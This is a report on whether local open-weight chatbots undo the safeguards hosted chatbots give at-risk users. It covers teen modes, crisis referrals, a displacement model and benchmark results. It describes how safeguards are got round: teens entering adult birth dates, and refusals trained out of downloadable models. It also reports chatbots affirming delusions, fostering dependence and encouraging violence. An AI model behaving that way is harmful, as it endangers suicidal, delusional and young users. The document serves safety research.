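# Whether open-weight local models undermine chatbot safeguards for vulnerable users

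## Chatbot safeguards and the people they are meant to protect

Companies that run chatbots build in protections for users who may come to harm. If someone tells ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that they want to die, it may give them a crisis line number and suggest they talk to a doctor or a friend, and it may decline to continue the conversation they wanted. The user can then accept what the chatbot offers, stop using it, or switch to another chatbot without the protection. Switching has become easier since AI developers began publishing models that anyone can download and run at home. The protection may do no good overall if most of these users switch to something worse, but it can still help if few do. It is hard to find out how many switch, because a company cannot see what users do after they leave.

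A *hosted chatbot*, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, runs on a company's servers, so the company can see, limit and change its use. *Provider-side protections are* the safeguards that the company applies, such as crisis responses, age checks, monitoring or content limits. *Displacement* is movement from a restricted product, place or service to a substitute, and the *displacement rate* is the share of affected users who switch instead of staying or stopping. The *break-even rate* is the displacement rate that exactly cancels the safeguard's benefit. *Friction* is the money, skill, equipment, time and searching that a switch requires, and more friction should mean fewer switches.

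Researchers have studied displacement for much longer outside AI. In suicide prevention, they have studied *means restriction*, which makes a method harder to reach or less lethal. People in drug policy have long argued over *harm reduction*, which tries to lower the damage from a risky behaviour without requiring that it stop. Researchers have also studied age-checked websites and *deplatforming*, the removal of a person or community from an online service.

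### Who is at risk, and how many

An *at-risk user* is a person more likely than others to be harmed by a chatbot, for example because of age, suicidal thoughts, psychosis, an eating disorder or dependence on the chatbot. Nobody has counted these people directly. Surveys measure who uses chatbots for emotional help, but that includes many people who are in no danger. OpenAI has scanned its traffic for signs of danger, but that covers only one product.

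About half of US adults use chatbots, and one in ten use them for emotional support, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Those who use them for emotional support number more than 25 million, or roughly one in five chatbot users. A smaller share said they used chatbots for companionship.

Using chatbots for mental-health advice is more common among young people. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, conducted in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for this purpose, which extrapolates to about 8.2 million people. About 43% of these users sought such advice at least monthly. A similar share of respondents, 19.8%, reported receiving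 professional counselling. A similar survey a year earlier had found that 13.1% used chatbots for mental-health advice, according to RAND's announcement of the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

In the survey by McBain and colleagues, people aged 18 to 21 had 3.65 times the odds of using a chatbot for advice that 12- to 14-year-olds had, after adjustment for other characteristics. Protections that end at 18 therefore miss the age group in the sample most likely to use chatbots this way. Of those who sought advice, 63% had told no one, so the chatbot company may be the only other party able to notice that something is wrong. These users may also be the most put off by a safeguard that notifies a parent, though the survey did not cover that.

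Adults keep this kind of secret too. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old former policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She later died. Her parents had known she was anxious and sleeping badly, and had put it down to her job search.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the closest thing to a count of people in acute danger. The company estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees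 one million users in mental distress* puts the head counts at 1.2 million for suicidal planning and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put the user base at 1.2 billion by October 2026. At the same rates, the counts would be 1.8 million and 840,000, but the rates are a year old and OpenAI warned that they might change materially.

These numbers can be too high or too low. The three groups overlap, so adding them up counts some people twice. Detecting rare events also produces false alarms, which OpenAI says it has to tolerate to catch a useful share of the real cases. But a person in crisis who writes nothing explicit is not counted. The estimates are also weekly, and a crisis may last only days, so more people must go through one over a year than in any single week.

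### The protections in late 2026

This section uses ChatGPT as its main example because OpenAI has described its protections in more detail than most companies, and outsiders have tested them. The basic protection is the crisis response. OpenAI trains its models to recognise distress, avoid affirming delusions, and direct people to helplines and professional care. ChatGPT also suggests a break during long sessions.

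In September 2025 OpenAI began switching conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company's stated reason, reported in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), is that these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also planned to let users add trusted contacts.

OpenAI has separate rules for minors. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, the company automatically gives a teen version of ChatGPT to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. This version restricts content on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex. It is also supposed to avoid using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. A parent who links an account can set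 Quiet Hours and receives an alert in "limited high-risk situations", which now include some related to eating disorders. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), an adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can verify their age and ask for the restrictions to be removed.

Companies can also close accounts or bar whole groups of users. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, has shut under-18s out of its open-ended chats. Some safeguards are more likely than others to push users to other chatbots. A helpline number gives the user little reason to leave because it only adds to the conversation, whereas a refusal, an alert to a parent or a ban takes away something the user wanted. A ban also forces the user to leave, and the company can then no longer notice if that person gets worse.

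### How well the protections work

According to OpenAI's own measurements, its October 2025 update cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the area. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model met those standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. On similar sets, the score rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even specialists often disagree about the right reply. The results are good evidence that the model moved towards OpenAI's standards, but the company did not measure whether users came to less harm.

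The main outside test had much worse results. It was run by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media for children. The institute gets part of its funding from industry, including makers of products it evaluates. Its researchers gave ChatGPT a set of prompts on teen accounts in July and early August 2026 and repeated the set after the teen version launched, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the warranted crisis referrals.

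Some results got worse with ChatGPT's teen version, according to the testers' own account in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). On prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as needing a crisis resource, the share of replies that gave a hotline fell from 33% before the teen version to 23% after it. The share of replies that sent the user to a particular professional, such as a doctor or therapist, fell from 68% to 58%. (The assessment's "one in four" evidently counts more than hotlines as a referral, since the two results would otherwise conflict.) ChatGPT told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before, so part of the change may be a shift from one kind of advice to another. OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, in which case the teen version would not be the whole cause.

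Refusals held up better. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play throughout. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that answers in a crisis had become shorter and generally better in substance. The rules on emotional dependence were less effective. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to the chatbot too much, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Teenagers can also still choose a "friendly" style and increase the chatbot's warmth, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out.

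The sharpest dispute was over parental alerts. Testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm, suicide or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Fowler reports four alerts across the broader testing, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI objected that a new link between parent and teen can take hours to become active, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. OpenAI's objection is fair for many of the new accounts, but it does not apply to the missed referrals.

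It also doesn't bear on age prediction, which may be the more serious failure. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. Fowler writes that ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version. The age software also uses how old an account is and when its owner is active, so a week-old test account may be harder to judge than a real teenager's. Even so, a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date could go at least a week without the protections.

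Human review does not make up for what chatbot safeguards miss. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

OpenAI has offered one figure on how users respond to a protection. Geo News reports that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. This is weak evidence without the same figure for chats that had no reminder, since plenty of chats end within five minutes anyway. Displacement is also hard to measure, because OpenAI can tell that a teenager closed ChatGPT but not whether they went to bed or opened another app.

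### Where a user can go

The easiest way for a teenager to avoid the teen version of ChatGPT is to open an account with an adult's birth date. The institute's evidence suggests that ChatGPT may keep treating that account as an adult's. People who do leave ChatGPT have three main destinations, which discussions of "unsafe AI" often fail to distinguish.

One alternative is another mainstream hosted chatbot. Switching takes almost no effort, because many people already have a second one to hand. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, with Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI next. A user who switches comes under another company's protections, which may be weaker or stronger.

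A *role-play platform* is a hosted service for talking with invented characters, often built on models that other firms have published. Character.AI is a well-known example, used by at most one in ten US adults. The operator can see the conversations and could add age checks or crisis responses. Whether it does depends on its policy and the law. Some operators attract customers by allowing what the large chatbots refuse.

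The remaining alternative is a *local model*, which runs on the user's own device, where its developer cannot observe it. The user needs suitable hardware, has to install software and choose a model, and may get weaker answers. No company can then alert a parent, estimate the user's age or close an account.

"Open-weight", "local" and "unrestricted" describe different properties of a model, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as the same. A model is *open-weight* if anyone can download its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, and then run or alter it. *Local* refers to where a model runs, and an open-weight model is not necessarily local. A role-play platform, for example, may run one on its own servers, where customers use it like any other hosted chatbot. An *unrestricted* model, often called "uncensored", is an open-weight model that someone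 has altered so that it seldom refuses requests. It can run on a laptop, or a company can host it and charge for access.

Moving to a local model therefore removes some protections immediately and others only if someone strips them out. Parental alerts, age prediction, routing and account bans run on the hosting company's systems, so they do not come with a downloaded model. Developers train much of a model's tendency to refuse certain requests or suggest a helpline into its parameters. An unaltered open-weight model may therefore still refuse or suggest a helpline in some cases, if inconsistently, while a company-hosted website built on an unrestricted model may not.

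## When displacement cancels the benefit of a safeguard

A simple calculation shows how many users would have to leave for something worse before a safeguard does more harm than good, but the figures for it are hard to get.

### The break-even rate

Let *a* be the average harm per user on a hosted chatbot without the safeguard, *b* the average harm with it, and *c* the average harm at the place users move to. Harm can mean anything bad that a study could count, such as suicide attempts or hospital admissions, as long as all three terms use the same scale. If a share *m* of users move and the rest stay, the average harm across everyone who started on the hosted chatbot is:

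(1 − m)b + mc

The safeguard does good overall if this comes to less than *a*. When *c* is higher than *a*, that requires:

m < (a − b) / (c − b)

The right-hand side is the break-even rate. If *a* is 10, *b* is 6 and *c* is 20, the break-even rate is 4/14, or about 29%. Each person who stays gains 4 points and each person who moves loses 10, so it takes two and a half stayers to make up for one mover.

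Displacement most easily cancels the benefit of weak safeguards. If the safeguard cut harm only from 10 to 9, the break-even rate would be 1/11, or about 9%. A safeguard that annoys users and seldom works is therefore a poor choice even when few people leave over it.

If *c* is no higher than *a*, displacement cannot make things worse than they were before the safeguard, even if every user leaves. Users who stay face an average harm of *b*, users who leave face *c*, and neither is above *a*. To show that a safeguard backfires, a critic therefore has to show that the destination is worse than the chatbot was *without* the safeguard, not just worse than the chatbot with it.

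*c* is easy to misjudge from the product alone, because it also depends on how much people use the product. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in the US Institute of Medicine's tobacco book *Clearing the Smoke*, uses a formula from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, in which total harm is the harmfulness of each use, times how much each user uses, times the number of users. An unrestricted local model might be four times as harmful per hour as the unprotected hosted chatbot, but if people spend half as long on it because it is slow and awkward, *c* is only twice *a*. A role-play platform with milder replies could be just as harmful as the local model if people spend all night on it.

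Some users will stop using chatbots altogether. Call their share *s* and their average harm afterwards *d*. The safeguard then helps if:

m < [(a − b) + s(b − d)] / (c − b)

If a fifth of users stop and are better off for it, with *d* at 2, the break-even rate in the first example rises from 29% to 34%. But stopping can also hurt, since someone who has told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts may lose the only place they talk about them. If *d* is 12, the break-even rate falls to 20%.

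Tobacco researchers have a break-even figure based on real data. Snus, a moist tobacco that people hold in the mouth, is far less harmful than smoking, but saying so may attract people who would otherwise use no tobacco. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* (Lund and Vedoy, 2019) cites a modelling study which estimated that 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to offset the health gain from each smoker who switched to it. People have used snus long enough for researchers to know roughly which diseases it causes. Chatbots are too new for researchers to know their harms that well, so any value for *c* is still mostly a guess.

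### Why it matters who moves

The simple formula assumes that the people who move are typical users, and it can be far wrong if they aren't. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of users are at high risk, with harms of 100 without the safeguard, 60 with it and 200 at the destination. For the other 95%, the figures are 5, 3 and 10. Each group alone has the same break-even rate as before, about 29%. Average harm without the safeguard is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5, or 9.75.

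| Invented scenario | Average harm, all original users | Average harm, users who stay |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| Safeguard, nobody moves | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| 10% move, none at high risk | 6.55 | 6.17 |
| 10% move, at random | 7.22 | 5.85 |
| 10% move, including half of the high-risk users | 9.88 | 4.58 |
| 10% move, including all of the high-risk users | 13.20 | 3.00 |

The displacement rate is 10% in each of the last four rows, well under 29%. If the users who switch are a random 10%, the safeguard still removes about a quarter of the harm. If they include half of the high-risk users, average harm is about 9.9 and the safeguard does slightly more harm than good. Half is far above the break-even rate for high-risk users, and the added harm to them outweighs the benefit to everyone else.

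The right-hand column shows roughly what the company would see, since it has data only on the people who stay. Measured harm falls as more high-risk users leave. When half of them leave, it falls by more than half, while actual harm rises.

Selection of this kind happens with other safety measures. *Principles of Harm Reduction* cites research on US seat-belt laws suggesting that unsafe drivers may be the least likely to start wearing a belt. With chatbots, vulnerable users could be either more or less likely than others to switch to a local model. People who depend on a companion chatbot may be the most determined to find another, but someone in a crisis may have little energy for installing software, and a 13-year-old may not own a computer that can run a good model.

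*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a similar problem, in which an AI developer withholds a dangerous model from attackers and defenders alike. Withholding delays only those who cannot get something comparable another way. Skilled attackers can also strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, though the safeguards may still deter casual misuse. Each of the four release policies compared is best under some assumptions, so the paper does not support a general conclusion for or against restriction. At-risk users are not attackers, but they too will differ in how easily they can find a substitute.

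Commey models how long people take to find a substitute, which is useful here because *m* depends on how much time has passed. In the model, the share of people who have found a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt), where 1/λ is the average wait. If at-risk users take 30 days on average to find and set up another chatbot, about 10% would have moved after three days, 28% after ten days, and nearly everyone within a year. The three-day figure may matter most for a short suicidal crisis, and the one-year figure for long-term dependence on a companion chatbot. The model probably overstates the later figures because it assumes that everyone eventually finds a substitute, whereas some people give up looking.

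### What a study has to observe

To estimate these terms, researchers have to follow the same people before and after the safeguard is introduced, including those who leave. Otherwise they will mistake the departure of high-risk users for an improvement, as in the right-hand column of the table.

They also need a comparison group of similar people who did not encounter the safeguard. Users tend to trigger a crisis response at their worst moments, and many would feel better a week later anyway. Companies also keep changing their models, which can raise or lower harm independently of the safeguard. A company could solve both problems by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users first. Outsiders might compare users just below an age limit with users just above it, if the age check works.

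Finally, they have to measure how people are doing. Visits and posts are much easier to count but are a poor substitute. A jump in visits to a role-play platform after another service bans teenagers suggests that some of them moved. It doesn't measure *c*, because a visitor may leave after five minutes or stay for months. Forum posts about switching come only from people who like to post about it. Visits and account data also miss people who split their use. Someone might keep using ChatGPT for homework and take only the conversations about self-harm elsewhere, and OpenAI's records would still show them as a user who stayed.

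Local models make *m* especially hard to measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people can run an open model on their own machine, on a general cloud service or through a company that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer sees none of this use. A specialist host knows which models its customers use and could help with monitoring, but nobody can do this when the model runs on a home computer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that developers cannot trace misuse to its source either. Some of these researchers work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models.

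A website may record a model download, but nothing links that record to a ChatGPT account that someone has stopped using. Researchers can survey users about where they went, but the results depend on people admitting something that many of them keep secret.

### How much of the harm comes from open-weight models

If nobody could download a model, some users who met a safeguard would still go to another hosted chatbot, a forum or a search engine. So even a good estimate of displacement would not show how much of the resulting harm is due to open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues use the term *marginal risk* for the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology.

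The test proposed by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that would exist without open models, describes the defences already in place, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools. Open models added considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people, because users can adapt an open image model to a particular person and pass it on to people with no expertise.

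The test was designed for deliberate misuse, usually against someone else. An at-risk user is both the user and the person harmed, but the comparison works the same way. In the first example, *b* is 6. If 8% of users would move to places with an average harm of 15 without open-weight models, overall average harm would be 6.72. If 10% move when open-weight models are available, and the average harm there is 20, the overall average is 7.4. Displacement then adds 1.4 points to average harm, and open-weight models account for 0.68 of them, or just under half. Some of that share would come from role-play platforms that run open-weight models on their own servers, and the rest from local use. The safeguard is still well worth having, since average harm without it is 10.

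These figures are also invented, and real ones are scarce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

The choice of baseline can also change the answer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. If people compare each new unrestricted model only with the last one, every release can look harmless while *c* keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up.

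Companies could also use the comparison as an excuse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety policies that let a company weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. A chatbot company could similarly argue that crisis responses are pointless because users can get worse replies elsewhere. But the existence of a worse chatbot is evidence only about *c*. The company would also need to show that enough users move to it.

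### Does crime just move around the corner?

Criminologists have spent decades studying the objection that a restriction merely moves a problem elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. They found that displacement was the exception and that, where it did occur, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime the project achieved.

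The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports 572 separate checks for side effects across the evaluations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and 27% showed the opposite, a fall in crime that the project had not directly targeted. These are shares of checks, not of offenders who moved, so they cannot be used as *m* in the formula.

Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, give two explanations for these unexpected falls. Offenders are unsure how far the added risk extends, and they overestimate how much less worthwhile the crime has become. Similarly, a person whom ChatGPT refuses may assume that Gemini will refuse too and never try it. Someone else may move to a local model but remember the helpline number that ChatGPT gave them, which would make *c* lower than the local model's replies suggest.

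There is reason to expect more displacement among chatbot users than among burglars. Offenders prefer places and methods they know, and going somewhere unfamiliar takes effort and adds risk, but a second mainstream chatbot is a few clicks away and works much like the first. Installing a local model is more like learning a new kind of crime, which most opportunists won't bother to do, according to the policing guide. The guide also says that offenders driven by addiction are more likely to find another way. If dependent chatbot users behave similarly, a disproportionate share of those who switch will be at high risk.

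The guide also acknowledges that studies may miss displacement when offenders go somewhere that produces no data. The same is true of users who switch to a local model. Most of this research concerns people who harm others for gain. Britain's move away from poisonous household gas and the reformulation of opioid painkillers are closer comparisons, because both restrictions applied to the people they were meant to protect.

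## Local models: who runs them and which protections they lack

How well a person is protected after moving from ChatGPT to a local model depends on the model they pick and the app they run it in.

### What survives a download

The table shows what happens to each layer of protection when someone runs an unaltered open-weight model at home.

| Layer | After a download | Could an app maker restore it? |
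|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Survives, but varies between models | Further training could improve it |
| System instructions | Lost | Yes, cheaply |
| Classifiers | Lost | Yes, but nobody else receives the warning |
| Account history | Lost | Partly, from chats saved on the device |
| Age checks | Lost | Weakly, by asking for a birth date |
| Human review | Lost | Only by sending chats off the device |
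| Parental alerts | Lost | Only if the app can contact a parent |

Trained behaviour comes with the download, though people can remove a model's trained refusals and publish the altered version for others to use.

The quality of the trained behaviour seems to depend heavily on the developer. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) simulated 800 conversations with eight hosted models from four companies. In most of them, the user grew steadily more attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. Models from the same company encouraged this to a similar degree, and the differences between companies were larger, which suggests that training matters more than model size. If that also holds for open-weight models, careful training protects some local users even though the developer never sees their conversations.

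*System instructions* are text that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, to tell the model how to behave. They stay on the company's servers when someone downloads the model, but an app maker can easily write new ones. Many local apps also let the user edit or delete them.

*Classifiers* are separate programs that scan messages for signs of danger. A hosted chatbot can use the result to switch models, alert a parent or call in a human reviewer. An app maker could include a small classifier in a local app, but the app could only change the reply or show a message.

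Account history helps a company notice changes, such as messages that get darker over several weeks. OpenAI's age prediction also relies on this history. A local app could check the chats saved on the device, but the user can delete them. It would probably check age only by asking for a birth date, since stronger checks tend to involve an outside company.

Human review and parental alerts work only if the device sends information to someone else. A parent could install an app that runs the model locally and sends them warnings, which might suit a family with a young child. But a teenager who sets up a local model to avoid being watched would choose a different app.

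These layers matter when interpreting test results, because researchers usually reach hosted models through a programming interface, which lets software send messages straight to a model. The suicide-risk test in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) scores only the model's text and ignores pop-ups, timers and any handover to a human. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports 56 conversations with two ChatGPT models, through both the programming interface and the ordinary chat window, and found large differences between the two routes.

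Scores obtained through a programming interface therefore measure a hosted model without much of the product around it. In the break-even formula, they are closer to *a* than to *b* if the safeguard is an alert, an age check or a ban. They are useful here because a safeguard can backfire only if the destination is worse than *a*.

### Replies to suicidal messages

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested two hosted models and six unaltered open-weight ones on real posts about suicide and self-harm. The largest set was about 1,500 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Another AI model checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress, giving wrong information or agreeing with a harmful belief.

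The table shows what share of the replies to the Reddit posts had at least one fault. In the first test, the models had only a short instruction to be kind and helpful. In the second, they had a response plan that the researchers developed with clinicians.

| Model | Type | Short instruction | Clinicians' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hosted | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | 26.5% | 2.8% |
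| GPT-4o-mini | Hosted | 39.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open-weight | 48.8% | 2.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | Open-weight | 49.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Open-weight | 51.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-weight | 55.5% | 2.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Open-weight | 63.9% | 5.0% |

With the short instruction, the hosted models did better overall, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b had fewer faults than GPT-4o-mini, an older model that OpenAI hosts. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, did worst. The most common fault was inattention, in which the reply did not address what the person had disclosed.

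The clinicians' plan nearly closed the gap. It instructed the model to judge the level of risk silently and follow the steps for that level. For a crisis, the reply had to express concern, give emergency and helpline numbers, urge the person to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they were safe. The maker of a local app could include these instructions because they are plain text.

The real benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests. The checklist may favour replies that follow the plan, since both reflect similar ideas about what a good reply contains. Each test also involved only one post and one reply, so nobody knows whether the models would keep to the plan over a long conversation. Goel and colleagues did not measure whether the replies would help anyone.

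The researchers also tried telling the models that a post showed signs of suicide risk, with only a general request to be sensitive. On the Reddit posts, the share of faulty replies rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. An app maker who adds a classifier therefore also has to tell the model how to respond when the classifier detects risk.

Refusing to talk can also do harm. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 therapists and trainees to help assess an open model, OLMo-2-32b. They warn that a chatbot that withdraws when someone mentions suicide may leave the person feeling abandoned and discourage them from seeking help. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-mini refused or avoided engaging with 21.5% of the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B with 12.9%,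 and each of the other six models with 3.3% or less.

VERA-MH could provide a better comparison because it uses whole conversations. An AI model plays 100 invented users with different levels of suicide risk, and a second model judges whether the chatbot detects the risk, asks about it and guides the user to human care. Clinicians rated the same conversations, and their ratings matched the second model's about as closely as they matched each other's. The main results cover four hosted models and no open-weight ones. The code is public, and Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one provider at around $220, so a role-play platform or the maker of a local app could easily afford to run it.

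### Replies to delusions and attachment

Small open-weight models do much worse than the best hosted ones when a user has delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) compared four unaltered open-weight models with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. They wrote two versions of a 16-turn conversation for each user, one in which the user was only distressed and one in which the user also held a delusional belief, such as that the chatbot was conscious or that they had a spiritual mission. In the last four turns of both versions, the user talked about harming themselves or others.

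The two hosted models confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and the three smaller open-weight models did so in 53% to 61%. In the versions without delusions, every model stayed below 6%.

Delusions also made some models less likely to suggest help when the user talked about serious harm. OLMo-3-7B suggested professional or social support at least once during the last four turns in 66% of the conversations with distress alone, but in only 22% of those with delusions. Qwen3-30B did so in only 37% and 11%. When the researchers had the models rate the user's distress, they detected it almost as well with delusions as without, so the problem was in how they responded.

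Better instructions helped less with delusions than with suicidal posts. A standing safety instruction made the open-weight models suggest help more often, but did not significantly reduce how often they confirmed delusions. The only approach that did was to have the model first judge whether the user was delusional and then draft guidance for its own reply. That judgement was often wrong. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns that contained only distress. An app maker can probably get a decent response to an explicit suicidal message through instructions alone, but a safe response to delusions may require a better model.

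The open-weight models in this study were at a disadvantage because both Llama models date from 2024 and none of the four has more than 70 billion parameters. But people can run models of these sizes at home, so the comparison is reasonable for someone considering a move from a current hosted chatbot to a local model. For a user with delusions, *c* may well be far above *a*.

Larger open-weight models have compared better with hosted ones. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) introduced Psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusions grow over 12 turns. They tested six hosted models and two open-weight models too large for an ordinary home computer. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means the model agrees with the delusion or adds to it, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26 and GPT-5 averaged 0.42. The open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored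 0.88, better than GPT-4o at 1.08. DeepSeek V3.1, also open-weight, tied with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.26, and the hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worst at 1.34.

On that test, a user who switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to either open-weight model would have been no worse off, but one who switched from Claude would have been much worse off. The hosted chatbot a person leaves therefore matters as much as the model they switch to.

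Early results from Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, showed a wider gap. The test has an AI model play an impressionable user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points, while an open-weight DeepSeek model scored 22.4.

There is less evidence on emotional attachment. Singh and colleagues tested only hosted models, but they describe an earlier test, INTIMA, that also included the open-weight models Gemma-3 and Phi-4. INTIMA used 368 single messages, and replies that encouraged companionship were the most common.

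None of these tests covers eating disorders. Singh and colleagues also deliberately excluded minors, so a teenager might get different replies from the ones they measured.

### Unrestricted models

All the results so far are for open-weight models as their developers published them. Unrestricted models could be worse, but there is little evidence. Goel and colleagues came closest to testing one when they suppressed the tendency to refuse in two of their open-weight models. They tested each model on three sets of posts, which included every post it had originally refused. After the change, replies named the risk of suicide or self-harm less often in all six tests, and faulty replies became more common in five.

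The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from 2026, quotes Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre who had seen altered models with a "bubbly persona" encourage plans for violence. He worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. A model that responds enthusiastically to every idea would also be dangerous for a person with delusions or a suicide plan. A few demonstrations don't show how many unrestricted models behave like this.

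### How many people use them

The best data on open-weight models come from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from apps and individual users to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025, and role-play made up about 52% of that third, or about a sixth of all OpenRouter traffic.

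The study includes no local use, because OpenRouter requests go over the internet to companies that run the models on their servers. It describes the market that supplies role-play platforms and hobbyists, including people on small platforms that let them connect their own model.

The figures don't show the number of users either. Role-play uses a lot of tokens because the model normally reprocesses the earlier conversation before each reply, so a few devoted users can generate as much traffic as many casual ones. OpenRouter also categorised only about 0.25% of prompts and replies, which Aubakirova and colleagues explain came from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. People with something to hide may have been less likely to agree. The records don't include users' ages or states of mind.

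Open-weight models' share of role-play tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 30% in May 2025 to about 58% late in the year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that looser content filters are part of the attraction. That is plausible, since about 15% of role-play tokens were classified as adult content. But the researchers could not read the conversations, and lower prices may also have contributed.

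Counts of altered models are even harder to interpret. According to Michigan Public, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had altered by one method to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Other methods accounted for fewer models, so the total across all methods was higher than this count but less than double it.

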